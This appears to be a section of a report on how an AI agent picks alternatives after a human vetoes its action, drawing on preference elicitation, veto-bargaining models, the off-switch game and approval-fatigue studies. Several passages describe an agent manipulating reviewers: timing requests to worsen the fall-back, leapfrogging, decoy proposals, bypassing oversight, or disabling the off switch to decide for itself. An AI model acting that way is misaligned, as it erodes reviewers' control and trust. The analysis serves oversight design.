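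The assumption that fits a reviewer worst is that the system can put any options in the set and the person must pick one. A reviewer can always choose no action, so that option takes up a place in every set, whether or not it belongs there. If the server agent makes one proposal at a time, compression is the better recommendation, at 3.2 against 2.4 for the logs. But the reviewer would accept compression both when someone needs the backups and when irreversible deletions are banned, so the agent would never propose the logs, which are better in the first case. If the agent proposes the logs first, the reviewer accepts them only in the first case. After a veto, the agent proposes compression, which the reviewer accepts in the second. That order yields 4.0 in total, so the weaker recommendation is the better first proposal. However, it requires an extra decision from the reviewer in most cases,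 whereas showing both together yields 4.0 in one step.

Sometimes an agent has no basis for the probabilities. Viappiani and Boutilier prove a parallel result for *minimax regret*, which ignores probabilities and minimizes the worst-case regret, meaning how far a choice falls short of the best available option. Leaving the bigger disk aside, a reviewer who accepts a proposal without reading it could face a regret of up to 9 from deleting the logs, if irreversible deletions are banned and compression would have been worth 4. The worst-case regret is 4 for compression and 6 for no action. If the reviewer chooses well from the pair, the regret is zero in every case. The agent would therefore make the same decisions as it did with probabilities, which is reassuring given how rough those probabilities are.

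*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) applies the expected utility of selection to a situation much like a veto with the roles reversed. A machine has refused a person something, such as a loan, and the applicant wants to know what to change to get a different decision. Standard software might suggest cutting monthly expenses, which is useless advice for someone with high medical bills. The paper's system instead shows the applicant a few plans, typically two to four, asks which one they prefer, and updates its estimate of how much effort each step would take them. After a few questions, its plans required up to 50% less effort than plans that ignored personal preferences. The system also considers the order of steps, since getting a degree first can make it easier to get a better job. An agent that proposes several steps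 after a veto must also consider their order, because compressing a folder before moving it takes less work than moving it first.

### Options that bring out an unstated objection

People often don't know what they want until they see it, so a good list can also help the reviewer work out their objection. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, studied this with students looking for somewhere to live. Their *look-ahead principle* is that a system should suggest options that are not the best given the preferences the user has stated, but would probably become the best if the user stated one more. Seeing such an option gives the user a reason to mention that preference.

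In one example, a student has asked only for a low rent. She also wants an unfurnished place less than ten minutes from the university, but hasn't said so.

| Option | Rent in francs | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished | Chance of becoming a best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes | Already best |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes | 0.125 |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No | 0.451 |
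| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No | 0.494 |
| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No | 0 |
| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes | 0.025 |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No | 0 |

The system would show option 1, the cheapest, and then look for a suggestion to put next to it. The last column estimates the chance that a new preference would lift an option above everything that currently beats it. For option 4, the chance is 0.5 if the student cares about the type of accommodation, 0.2 if she cares about distance and 0.5 if she cares about furniture. Viappiani and colleagues assume an even chance that she has a preference about each, so the overall chance is 1 − (1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.25) = 0.494. Option 4 is the best suggestion, and it is also the place she would like most.

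Two simpler rules fail here. Showing extremes, such as the shortest distance, leads to option 6, which is expensive and furnished, so the student might conclude that she can't afford to live near the university. Showing whatever differs most from option 1 leads to option 5, which differs in every column. But option 3 is cheaper for anyone who wants an apartment or an unfurnished place, and option 2 suits anyone who wants to live 32 minutes away. An agent that responds to a veto with the action least like its first choice may make the same mistake.

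Deleting the logs is a suggestion of this kind. Its average value is 0, well below that of compression, but it becomes the best option if the agent learns that the only problem with its first choice was that someone needs the backups. A reviewer who sees it might reply, "Yes, nobody needs those. I only wanted to keep the backups."

Viappiani and colleagues tested the principle with 40 volunteers, mostly undergraduates. Each searched a database of student housing twice, using a different version of a tool each time. One version showed the six places that best matched the preferences stated so far, and the other showed three of those and three suggestions. The volunteers then went through all 100 places in detail to find their true favourite. Decision accuracy was the share who had already found that favourite with the tool.

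The 20 people in the first group began without suggestions, and 45% of them found their favourite. This rose to 80% after they used the version with suggestions. The paper's headline gain of "up to 78%" is the relative increase, which equals 35 percentage points. The second group used the tools in reverse order, and the share who found their favourite fell from 72% with suggestions to 67% without them.

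People might do better in a second search simply through practice, and the second group helps check for this. Its accuracy did not rise in the second search, though it also had less room to improve. The fairest comparison is between the two groups' first searches, where accuracy was 45% without suggestions and 72% with them, but with so few people the difference could be chance. Volunteers also needed fewer rounds of searching with suggestions, about four compared with six. When the researchers put both versions online, 63 active users added an average of 1.46 preferences during their search with suggestions and 0.64 without. A statistical test of whether people chose better because they stated more preferences, as the principle implies, was inconclusive.

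In simulations with nine hidden preferences of mixed kinds, look-ahead suggestions uncovered about 87% of the preferences, compared with 18% for the most varied suggestions and 5% for random ones. But the simulated users mentioned a preference whenever it would make a suggestion the best option, which is how the principle assumes people behave.

Real reviewers will probably benefit less than the students did. The students were looking for a home for themselves and spent several minutes on each search, while a reviewer may give the agent a few seconds. But a reviewer who has just vetoed an action already has an objection, which should be easier to bring out than a preference they have never thought about.

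### Letting an AI narrow the choice

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (October 2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues measured what happens when a person has to choose from a list that an AI has drawn up. In their experiment, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, and the player tries to save as many as possible. At each step the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, while the other burning tiles may spread it to their neighbours.

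An AI that had learned the game by trial and error scored every burning tile from 0 to 1. The system greyed out tiles whose scores were too far below the best one, and the player had to pick from the rest. The researchers varied how large a gap was allowed. At 0, the player could make only the AI's move, and at 1 they could pick any burning tile. Adding a small random boost to the scores made the results change smoothly between these two settings, which helped the researchers search for the best one.

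Players did best with a distance of about 0.1. They then did 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone, measured by how much of the forest was lost. Most of the gain over unaided players came from the AI, which was much better at the game than they were. Human judgement added the 2.31% gain over the AI alone, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

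This method usefully varies the number of options, showing the player few others when one action is clearly best and more when many are close. But the result depends on the scores. With the gigabyte scores from the earlier ranking of the server agent's options, a distance of 0.1 would leave the reviewer only one alternative, deleting all the backups except the latest. The agent has to rescore its options to account for the veto before narrowing the choice.

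The game also differs from a veto in several ways. Players had to put out a fire at every step, so they couldn't choose to do nothing, and they couldn't pick a greyed-out tile even if they knew it was the better choice. The AI had performed well on thousands of similar positions, while the server agent has just made a proposal that the reviewer rejected. Straitouri and colleagues point out that they tested a single toy game and that high-stakes uses would have to account for safety and fairness. The experiment is good evidence that a shortlist can beat both a free choice and a single answer, but not that a reviewer should have to choose from it.

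Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, explain in theory why a shortlist can help. In their model, an algorithm and a person each rank the same items imperfectly. The algorithm shows its top few, and the person picks one. If the two are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, a list of exactly two gives a better chance of getting the best item than either would have alone. The person sometimes picks the best item when the algorithm ranked it second, and sometimes passes it over when the algorithm ranked it first, but the former happens more often.

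Suppose the agent ranks the best option first 60% of the time and second 25% of the time, and the reviewer recognises the best option in four cases out of five. The reviewer then picks the best option when it is ranked second in 20% of all cases and rejects it when it is ranked first in 12%, so the chance of success rises from 60% to 68%. On the server, the agent and the reviewer plausibly make independent mistakes, because the agent knows the files and the reviewer knows the teams.

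In Donahue and colleagues' model, the benefit disappears if the person's own ranking shifts towards the order on the screen, and the person and the algorithm together then always do worse than the algorithm alone. Suppose the reviewer picks the first of the two options nine times out of ten, regardless of which is better. They now rescue the best option in 2.5% of cases but reject it in 6%, so the chance of success falls to 56.5%.

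### Reversibility, ease of checking and distance from the veto

The values in the table are guesses, and the agent has just guessed wrong, so it makes sense to give some extra weight to features that limit the damage from another mistake, even though the values should in principle already include everything that matters.

The most obvious criterion is whether anyone can undo the action. Suppose the agent offers to move the logs to another machine for a week before deleting them. A reviewer who forbids irreversible deletions can then cancel in time, which might reduce the loss from 5 to 1. The proposal is still worth 2.4 with a reviewer who chooses well, because they would have vetoed it in that case anyway, but its value with one who accepts it unread rises from 0 to 1.6. Reversibility therefore protects against approvals that the reviewer didn't think through.

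But an agent can easily misjudge what is reversible. Anyone can decompress the backups tomorrow, but that won't help if compressing them makes tonight's job miss its deadline. Making an action reversible can also defeat its purpose. For example, moving the logs to a trash folder on the same disk is safe but doesn't free any space.

A reviewer is more likely to choose well when a proposal is easy to check. "Delete the log files in this folder that are over a year old" is easier to check than a script that does the same thing. But the agent shouldn't prefer an option merely because it is easy to check. With the values in the table, deleting the logs is worth 2.4 if every reviewer checks it properly, while compression is worth 2.4 even if nobody does. Making a good option easier to check is often better, for example by first compressing one small file and restoring it as a test.

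Distance from the vetoed action is the hardest of these features to use. It helps to avoid near-duplicates, but as the student housing example shows, a very different action can still be a poor suggestion. If the agent knows the possible objections, it can compare the options under each one, and distance adds nothing. Distance becomes useful when the agent has reserved some probability for "something else", because an action that touches different files, owners and systems is less likely to run into an objection that nobody has listed. The agent should give distance more weight as that probability increases.

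These features often conflict. Deleting the logs leaves the backups alone, which makes it very different from the vetoed action, but it can't be undone. Compression is easy to undo but changes the files the reviewer may have been protecting. Asking for a bigger disk is reversible, easy to understand and acceptable whatever the reviewer's objection was, but it is worth only 1. An agent that added up points for each kind of safety would ask for a bigger disk every time.

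It is therefore better to use these features to exclude options than to add them to the score. A simple rule is to exclude any option that would be worse than doing nothing, on average, if the reviewer accepted it unread. This rules out deleting all the backups but the latest (−8). Ordinary deletion of the logs is right at the threshold, and moving the logs away for a week is well above it. The agent can then choose the set with the highest expected utility of selection from the remaining options, and use reversibility or ease of checking to decide between sets that are nearly equal.

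### Whether to mark a favourite

Design guidance tends to favour a clear recommendation. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to offer varied options but not too many, to describe briefly how similar ones differ, and to put the most likely one first. It also suggests selecting that option by default where that makes sense, so that people can move on without reading the rest. This is sensible for choosing a photo filter, but after a veto, a person who accepts the default without reading the other options may approve an action nearly as bad as the one they just stopped.

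The order of the list matters even without a default, because some reviewers will accept the first item without reading it. The agent should therefore rank options by their value to those reviewers rather than by how likely each option is to be acceptable. On the server, both rules put compression first. It is worth 2.4 to those reviewers while the logs are worth nothing, and it has a 0.8 probability of being acceptable, compared with 0.4 for the logs. But the rules can disagree. An action that is worth 3 nine times out of ten and −50 the tenth time is very likely to be acceptable, yet it would do harm on average if reviewers accepted it unread.

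Selecting compression by default is harder to justify. According to the table, it gives inattentive reviewers a value of 2.4, compared with 0 if the default were to do nothing. But that value is 4 − 8*p*, where *p* is the probability that nothing may change tonight, so it is negative when *p* exceeds one half. The estimate of 0.2 for *p* comes from the same agent that judged the first deletion acceptable, so it may be too low. Unless the disk is about to fill up, it seems wiser to leave every option unselected and make the reviewer click on one.

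Marking a favourite can also undermine the benefit of having two judges, because if the label "recommended" pulls the reviewer towards the agent's ranking, the reviewer's mistakes are no longer independent of the agent's. The agent can avoid much of this by giving the facts behind its ranking instead of the ranking itself. It could write "frees the most space, can't be undone" next to the logs, and "keeps every file, uses a lot of processing power tonight" next to compression. The reviewer can then apply what they know about the teams and the job. The agent also learns more about the reason for the veto from their choice, because the choice isn't just a response to the label.

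The agent should still say which option it prefers when it knows something the reviewer has no time to check, for instance that the disk will be full in twenty minutes and only one option works that fast. It should mark that option and give the reason, so that a reviewer who knows the reason is wrong can ignore the recommendation. If there is more time, the agent can let the reviewer choose first and speak up only if it sees a problem with the choice.

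## When the system's aims differ from the human's

So far, the server agent has tried to do what the reviewer wants and has made mistakes only because it lacked information. But an agent may have other aims, for example because its training rewarded it for every gigabyte it freed, or because the company that runs it earns a commission on whatever the agent sells. The reviewer can still veto any proposal, but the agent decides what to propose next. Economists and political scientists have studied this situation, called *veto bargaining*, since the 1970s, usually with legislatures and voters in mind.

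### One proposal, take it or leave it

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) considered an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget to local voters. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want.

Later authors represent the model's options as points on a line. In the server example, each point can be the share of the old backups that the agent deletes, starting with the oldest. No action is at 0. The agent's ideal is 1, the whole folder, and the reviewer's is 0.4, because the newest 60% may still be useful. With linear losses, each side loses one unit of value per unit of distance from its ideal. If no action is worth 0 to both, deleting a share *a* is worth 0.4 − |0.4 − *a*| to the reviewer and *a* to the agent.

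| Share deleted | Value to the reviewer | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no action) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 1 |

The reviewer would veto deleting the whole folder but prefers deleting any share of it below 0.8 to no action. An agent that knows this and can make only one proposal will propose just under 0.8, and the reviewer will accept. The veto has prevented a loss, but the reviewer is barely better off than with no action, and the agent gets nearly all the benefit of the agreement.

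Vetoing again doesn't help, because the agent can keep repeating the same proposal and the reviewer has no better offer to wait for. A reviewer who could credibly refuse any deletion above 0.4 would do much better. This is easier in software than in politics, because the reviewer can set a rule beforehand that blocks larger deletions.

The agent's power also depends on how bad the no-action option is. Suppose the disk is about to fill up, so doing nothing is now worth −0.3 to the reviewer. Deleting the whole folder, at −0.2, is now the better choice, so the reviewer would approve what they vetoed last week. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the official can't influence the fall-back budget. An agent often can influence its fall-back, for example by waiting until the disk is nearly full before it asks.

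By this reasoning, most voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without their approval, a result Romer and Rosenthal call "seemingly perverse." On the server, suppose the agent has standing permission to delete the oldest 20% of the backups and will do so after a veto. A veto then leads to a deleted share of 0.2 instead of 0, so the largest share the reviewer would accept falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The agent proposes 0.6, and the reviewer gains 0.2 instead of nothing.

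Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model in Oregon, where a school district's fall-back budget depended on its spending in 1916. They predicted that, other things being equal, districts that had spent little in 1916 would approve higher budgets, because rejecting a proposal would leave them with less money.

### Several proposals when the agent doesn't know the reviewer's ideal

An agent that doesn't know what the reviewer wants can learn from vetoes, and the reviewer can take this into account when deciding whether to veto. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) analyses what happens if the proposer can keep making proposals.

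Suppose one of two reviewers is on duty, and the agent can't tell which. The cautious reviewer would ideally delete 40% of the backups, and the bold reviewer 70%. The bold reviewer would also rather delete the whole folder than do nothing. The agent assigns a 75% probability to the bold reviewer being on duty.

If the reviewers lose little by waiting, an agent that proposes 1 and comes down to just under 0.8 after a veto gets only about 0.8 from either of them. The cautious reviewer accepts the second proposal. The bold reviewer expects the lower proposal and vetoes the first one to get it, because deleting everything is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to them and deleting 80% is worth 0.6.

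Ali and colleagues show that the agent can do better by starting low, which they call *leapfrogging*:

1. The agent proposes just under 0.4.
2. The cautious reviewer accepts, because this is almost exactly what they want.
3. The bold reviewer vetoes it, expecting a proposal of 1 next, which is worth as much to them as 0.4. The agent makes its first proposal slightly lower than 0.4 to allow for the cost of waiting.
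4. After the veto, the agent knows that the bold reviewer is on duty. It proposes 1 and has no reason to come down, so the bold reviewer accepts.

| Plan | Cautious reviewer's gain | Bold reviewer's gain | Agent's average, if the bold reviewer has a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 0.8 for both | About 0 | About 0.6 | About 0.80 |
| Just under 0.4, then 1 | About 0.4 | About 0.4 | About 0.85 |

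If *m* is the probability that the reviewer is bold, leapfrogging yields about 0.4(1 − *m*) + *m*, which exceeds 0.8 when *m* is above two thirds. When *m* is below two thirds, the agent makes successively lower proposals, ending at 0.8. If the reviewer is very likely to be bold, the agent opens with 1. A bold reviewer sometimes accepts this, and after a veto the agent chooses at random between lowering its proposal to 0.8 and leapfrogging.

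Leapfrogging helps the cautious reviewer, who gets nearly their ideal instead of nothing, but it leaves the bold reviewer worse off. When there is a 75% chance that the reviewer is bold, the average gain to reviewers falls from 0.45 to 0.40.

Someone reading the log afterwards would see a reviewer refuse to delete 40% of the backups and then agree to delete all of them, and would probably suspect a mistake. The bold reviewer's veto also breaks the earlier rule of inference that a vetoed action must be worse than doing nothing. The vetoed action was worth nearly 0.4 more than doing nothing, but the reviewer vetoed it because of what they expected next.

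Other outcomes are possible because a bargaining game can have several *equilibria*, which are sets of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. When the human's ideal can lie anywhere in a continuous range, Ali and colleagues construct one equilibrium that favours the human. The proposer starts with a demanding offer but comes down so quickly that the human gets roughly their ideal, unless it is extreme. In another equilibrium, the proposer does almost as well as if it could commit to its whole plan in advance. Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to norms, meaning what each side expects of the other. They do not show that an equilibrium favouring the human exists in the two-reviewer example when the bold reviewer's probability is above two thirds.

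All this assumes that reviewers plan ahead. A hurried reviewer may approve the first proposal that beats doing nothing. The agent can then start at 1 and come down in small steps. The bold reviewer approves 1 immediately, the cautious one approves something just under 0.8, and the agent averages about 0.95 without needing to know which reviewer is on duty. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) has a section on exploiting a sequence of elections. For most people clicking through permission requests, this step-by-step approach is probably a more realistic danger than leapfrogging.

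### Menus can protect the human

In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021) let the proposer offer a menu. The human can pick any option on it or veto them all. A system that shares the human's aims offers several options to help them choose well, while a self-interested one does so to avoid a veto. Sometimes the self-interested system's best menu is every action between 0 and its own ideal, which Kartik and colleagues call *full delegation*. A reviewer whose ideal is 0.4 can then choose 0.4 instead of having to accept nearly 0.8.

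Full delegation, in which the agent removes no options, is optimal for the agent if the probability density of the reviewer's ideal decreases from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent instead removes everything between 0.4 and 0.6 to push the reviewer upwards. A reviewer whose ideal is 0.55 moves up to 0.6, but one whose ideal is 0.45 moves down to 0.4. Because lower ideals are more common than higher ones, the agent loses more than it gains.

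The general condition also covers agents that dislike risk. Let *F*(*v*) be the probability that the human's ideal is at most *v*, *f*(*v*) the density, *u*′(*v*) the slope of the agent's utility, and κ the smallest value of −*u*″ between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the utility curves. Full delegation is optimal if

κ*F*(*v*) − *u*′(*v*)*f*(*v*)

never decreases as *v* goes from 0 to 1. With linear losses, κ is 0 and *u*′ is 1, so the condition reduces to a density that never increases. A sufficiently risk-averse agent also offers everything, whatever the shape of the density. But the range of possible ideals has to extend down to 0. If the agent is sure that every reviewer wants to delete at least 20%, it can leave out everything below 0.4, because a reviewer whose ideal is 0.2 will still accept that.

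If the density falls linearly from 2 at *v* = 0 to 0 at *v* = 1, and losses are also linear, the agent's best single proposal is 2/3. Reviewers veto this proposal 56% of the time, and it gives the agent an average of 0.30 and the reviewer 0.17. A full menu gives each an average of 0.33, so both prefer it.

If the density instead rises in a straight line from 0 to 2, the agent does best by offering only its own ideal. Its average gain is then 0.75, compared with 0.67 from a full menu, while the reviewer's average gain falls from 0.67 to 0.42. Kartik and colleagues find more generally that a proposer choosing the lowest option on a menu offers a narrower choice if it expects the human's ideal to be closer to its own. So a reviewer who usually approves large deletions may get fewer options.

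The same reasoning applies to a shopping agent that earns more commission on better headphones. In Kartik and colleagues' version, a salesperson shows every product if most customers don't value quality highly, and only the top product if most do.

Reviewers should also be careful about what they tell such an agent. If each customer reveals exactly what they want, the seller can offer each of them a single product tailored to the most they will accept. According to Kartik and colleagues, no customer does better when everyone reveals their preferences than when nobody does, and some do worse unless the seller would have shown only one product anyway. The earlier case for asking why the reviewer vetoed an action therefore applies to agents that share the reviewer's aims. A self-interested agent could use an honest answer to propose 0.8.

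The people in charge can require a full menu of options even when offering one doesn't benefit the agent. In American criminal law, a jury may be able to convict a defendant of a less serious offence included in the one charged, such as manslaughter instead of murder. In Kartik and colleagues' simplified model, this forces the prosecutor to offer every verdict from acquittal up to the charge. Server software could similarly show a slider next to every deletion request, letting a reviewer approve any smaller share. This works well for amounts, but software can't as easily force an agent to list alternatives that nobody else has thought of.

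In politics too, a veto sometimes gives the person who cast it more choice. In 2007, President George W. Bush vetoed an Iraq war funding bill that set a deadline for withdrawing US troops. Kartik and colleagues recount that Congress then replaced the deadline with vague criteria that left more to the president's discretion.

### An agent that shares the human's aims but doesn't know them

The agent in the bargaining models is often unsure what the human wants, but it uses what it learns to pursue its own goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for the human, although it doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

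Suppose the server agent has this goal and believes that deleting the backups has a 70% chance of being worth 6 to the reviewer and a 30% chance of being worth −8. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.8, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it asks a reviewer who always chooses correctly, the reviewer approves the good deletion and vetoes the bad one, so asking is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. That is 2.4 more than acting immediately, even though the agent expected the deletion to be good. It has no reason to get around a veto, because a veto means the deletion would have been harmful.

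Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any belief the robot might hold. If *U* is the unknown value of acting and the human never makes mistakes, the gain from letting the human decide, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

Δ = min(E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0))

The first term is the good the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

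Asking is less valuable when the reviewer makes mistakes. If the reviewer is wrong 25% of the time, asking is worth 2.55, still more than the 1.8 from acting immediately. But if the agent is 95% sure that the deletion is good, acting immediately is worth 5.3, and asking is better only if the reviewer is wrong less than about 7% of the time. An agent that is completely certain will let the human decide only if the human never makes mistakes. Sometimes the agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. The danger is that an agent that is confident but wrong will also refuse to defer to a sensible reviewer.

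Designers can't secure deference by making the agent as unsure as possible, because that would make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. Deference is therefore harder to achieve in an agent with many alternatives.

The guarantee can also fail when the agent knows something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that also involves deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The agent has code that works on just one of the versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

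| Human's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, a human with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and a human with version 2.0 should agree. This gives an average result of 1. If the agent instead runs the code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about the other code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the human, even though the agent and the human want the same thing and the human reasons perfectly.

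The agent could avoid this by telling the human which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can tell the human everything it has observed, it loses nothing by leaving the decision to the human. But they also find that the agent can defer less when communication is limited than when there is none. So a permission request that gives only part of the relevant information may not make the agent more willing to accept a veto.

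In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) raises two more basic objections. An agent might not value learning, and even one that does might not be certain it will learn the human's actual preferences. An agent that considers vetoes an unreliable guide to what the human wants has less reason to follow them.

The off-switch game also ends with the veto, so it gives a reason to accept a "no" but no guidance on what to propose next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot can learn about the human's wishes in some other way, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, find them out, and then decide for itself. After a veto, the server agent might similarly start reading the teams' messages to find out whether anyone needs the backups.

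### Whether training on approval rewards decoys

Suppose developers train an agent by giving it a point whenever a reviewer eventually approves one of its proposals. The agent might learn to open with a *decoy*, a proposal so bad that the next one looks moderate. If a veto followed by an approval earned more points than a reasonable first proposal, training would make that sequence more common, even if the agent didn't plan it.

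In the bargaining models, a decoy doesn't help by making the next proposal look moderate, because the human compares each proposal with doing nothing and with what they expect later. It works only if refusing one proposal makes people more willing to accept the next. Suppose reviewers approve a proposal 60% of the time on its own and 75% of the time after vetoing a decoy. If the agent can make two proposals and uses the first as a decoy, it scores an average of 0.75 points.

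An honest agent can also make two proposals. If it starts with the same reasonable proposal and its alternative also has a 60% chance of approval, the chance that one of them is approved is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, so the agent would do worse by using its first turn on a decoy. A decoy helps only if the honest agent's alternative has less than about a 38% chance of approval after a veto. That could easily happen when the alternative is nearly the same as the vetoed proposal, so an agent that is bad at finding alternatives has more to gain from decoys.

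The scoring rule also affects which agent scores higher. Suppose the honest agent's alternative has only a 20% chance, so the agent scores 0.68 and the decoy scores higher. If each veto subtracts 0.2 points, the decoy's score falls to 0.50 and the honest agent's to 0.54. But a penalty for vetoes also rewards an agent for avoiding the reviewer, for example by using actions that need no permission. Extra points for recovering well from a veto would be worse, because the agent can earn them only if the reviewer vetoes something.

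There is indirect evidence that training on approval can reward appearances. Garber and colleagues cite Lang and colleagues (2024), who showed that when human evaluators see only part of what a system does, training on their feedback can lead it to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws. Çağatan and Zhao similarly found that training on a visible reward widened the gap between that reward and a hidden safety objective. Both results make decoys more plausible, but a decoy is an openly bad first proposal, which is different from a hidden flaw.

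A direct and fairly simple test for decoys would be to train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, allowing one a single proposal and the other a second proposal after a veto. If the second copy's first choices became more extreme while its final proposals stayed about the same, that would be good evidence of decoys. A high rate of vetoes alone would not be enough, because a badly trained agent also makes bad first proposals.

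### Where the bargaining models fit present agents badly

In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) writes that the model he developed with Romer "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Applying it to AI agents creates further problems.

The models assume that the proposer consistently pursues a fixed ideal. An agent built on a language model may behave differently when someone rewords its instructions. The assumption fits better when a company has a steady financial interest, as with the commission on headphones, because the company can keep adjusting the agent until sales rise.

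The agent's options also rarely lie on a single line. Moving the backups to cheaper storage frees as much space on the server as deleting them and keeps every file. An agent rewarded for free space can then get nearly all of its reward, and a reviewer who wants to keep the files can get nearly everything they want. On the line, any gain for the agent beyond 0.4 is a loss for the reviewer. Searching for different kinds of alternatives can therefore remove some conflicts that look unavoidable when the agent can only choose how much to delete.

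Romer and Rosenthal trace the official's power in the models to a monopoly on making proposals. But a reviewer can usually edit the agent's command, type a different one or ask another agent for ideas. These options should considerably reduce the first agent's power, provided the reviewer knows enough to use them. If only the agent has examined the disk, it keeps most of its monopoly.

The system and the human also differ in how much delay matters to them. Ali and colleagues assume that delay reduces the value of the eventual outcome by the same proportion for both. But a software agent can wait all night for an answer, while a reviewer with forty requests to read wants to finish. Holding out for a better proposal is therefore harder on the human than it is in the models.

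Kartik and colleagues assume that the proposer can commit to not offering a second menu after a veto. A legislature can't easily make that commitment, but the owner of the server can enforce it by programming the software to accept only one menu per task. Kartik and colleagues believe that the commitment doesn't matter when full delegation is optimal, because the first menu already contains everything the human could reasonably want from the proposer. It matters more when the proposer would rather leave something out.

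Finally, these models assume that the human knows exactly what each proposal would do and that the proposer does exactly what the human approved. In practice, a reviewer often sees only the agent's description. If the agent writes "delete the oldest 40%" and the command deletes 80%, the reviewer has approved something they would have vetoed, and no bargaining strategy would have helped. The software should therefore determine independently which files the command would delete and list them next to the agent's description.

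## How readily people accept the second proposal

A reviewer who has just refused to delete the old backups may approve deleting all but the latest, even though they would have vetoed that too if the agent had proposed it first. They may have answered so many requests that they no longer read them. They may trust the agent to have dealt with their objection. The new proposal may look modest next to the old one, or the reviewer may feel they should concede something because the agent has. It matters which of these explains the approval, because a remedy for one may not help with another and can make it worse.

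No published experiment seems to have measured how people treat an AI system's second recommendation after rejecting its first. The closest evidence concerns people who approve a stream of commands, send a letter an AI wrote, or respond to strangers' requests for favours.

### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention when a person must approve many proposals. Anthropic measured it in 2026, before making an automated check the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the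 command did no damage.

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands (143 of 1,053), while the automated check blocked 89% of them (937). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and missed only 6 that testers caught. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check performed equally well throughout.

The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that they couldn't damage anything in a study. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, and it doesn't report what share of harmless commands the check would have blocked by mistake. Fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%, because people who got through fifty prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The early figure is more worrying. Testers who had seen few prompts still missed about five in six dangerous commands,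 so long sessions can't be the main reason for the misses.

Part of the reason may be what the prompts show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the user's review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, which some people prefer to answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

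According to Claude Code's usage figures, users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information. Most approval prompts in commercial products instead show a raw command on a single line, which gives reviewers very little information.

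The gap between 3% and 39% reflects more than attention. Most commands are harmless and should be approved. A plan can be wrong in more ways, it arrives before any work has been done, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. Still, an alternative offered after a veto is more like a plan than a routine command, because it changes how the agent will do the task, so it makes sense to present it like a plan. The server agent should show which files it would delete, how old they are, how much space that would free and whether anyone could restore them, with the command underneath for those who want it. If one approval covers several commands, the agent should list them all, or the reviewer will approve some without seeing them.

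People may still approve excessive actions when they see fewer prompts. In Yan's experiment, people who had written standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower than when people were asked about every action. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, participants approved 133 at the time. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show what caused the difference, but having written rules may have made people feel already protected.

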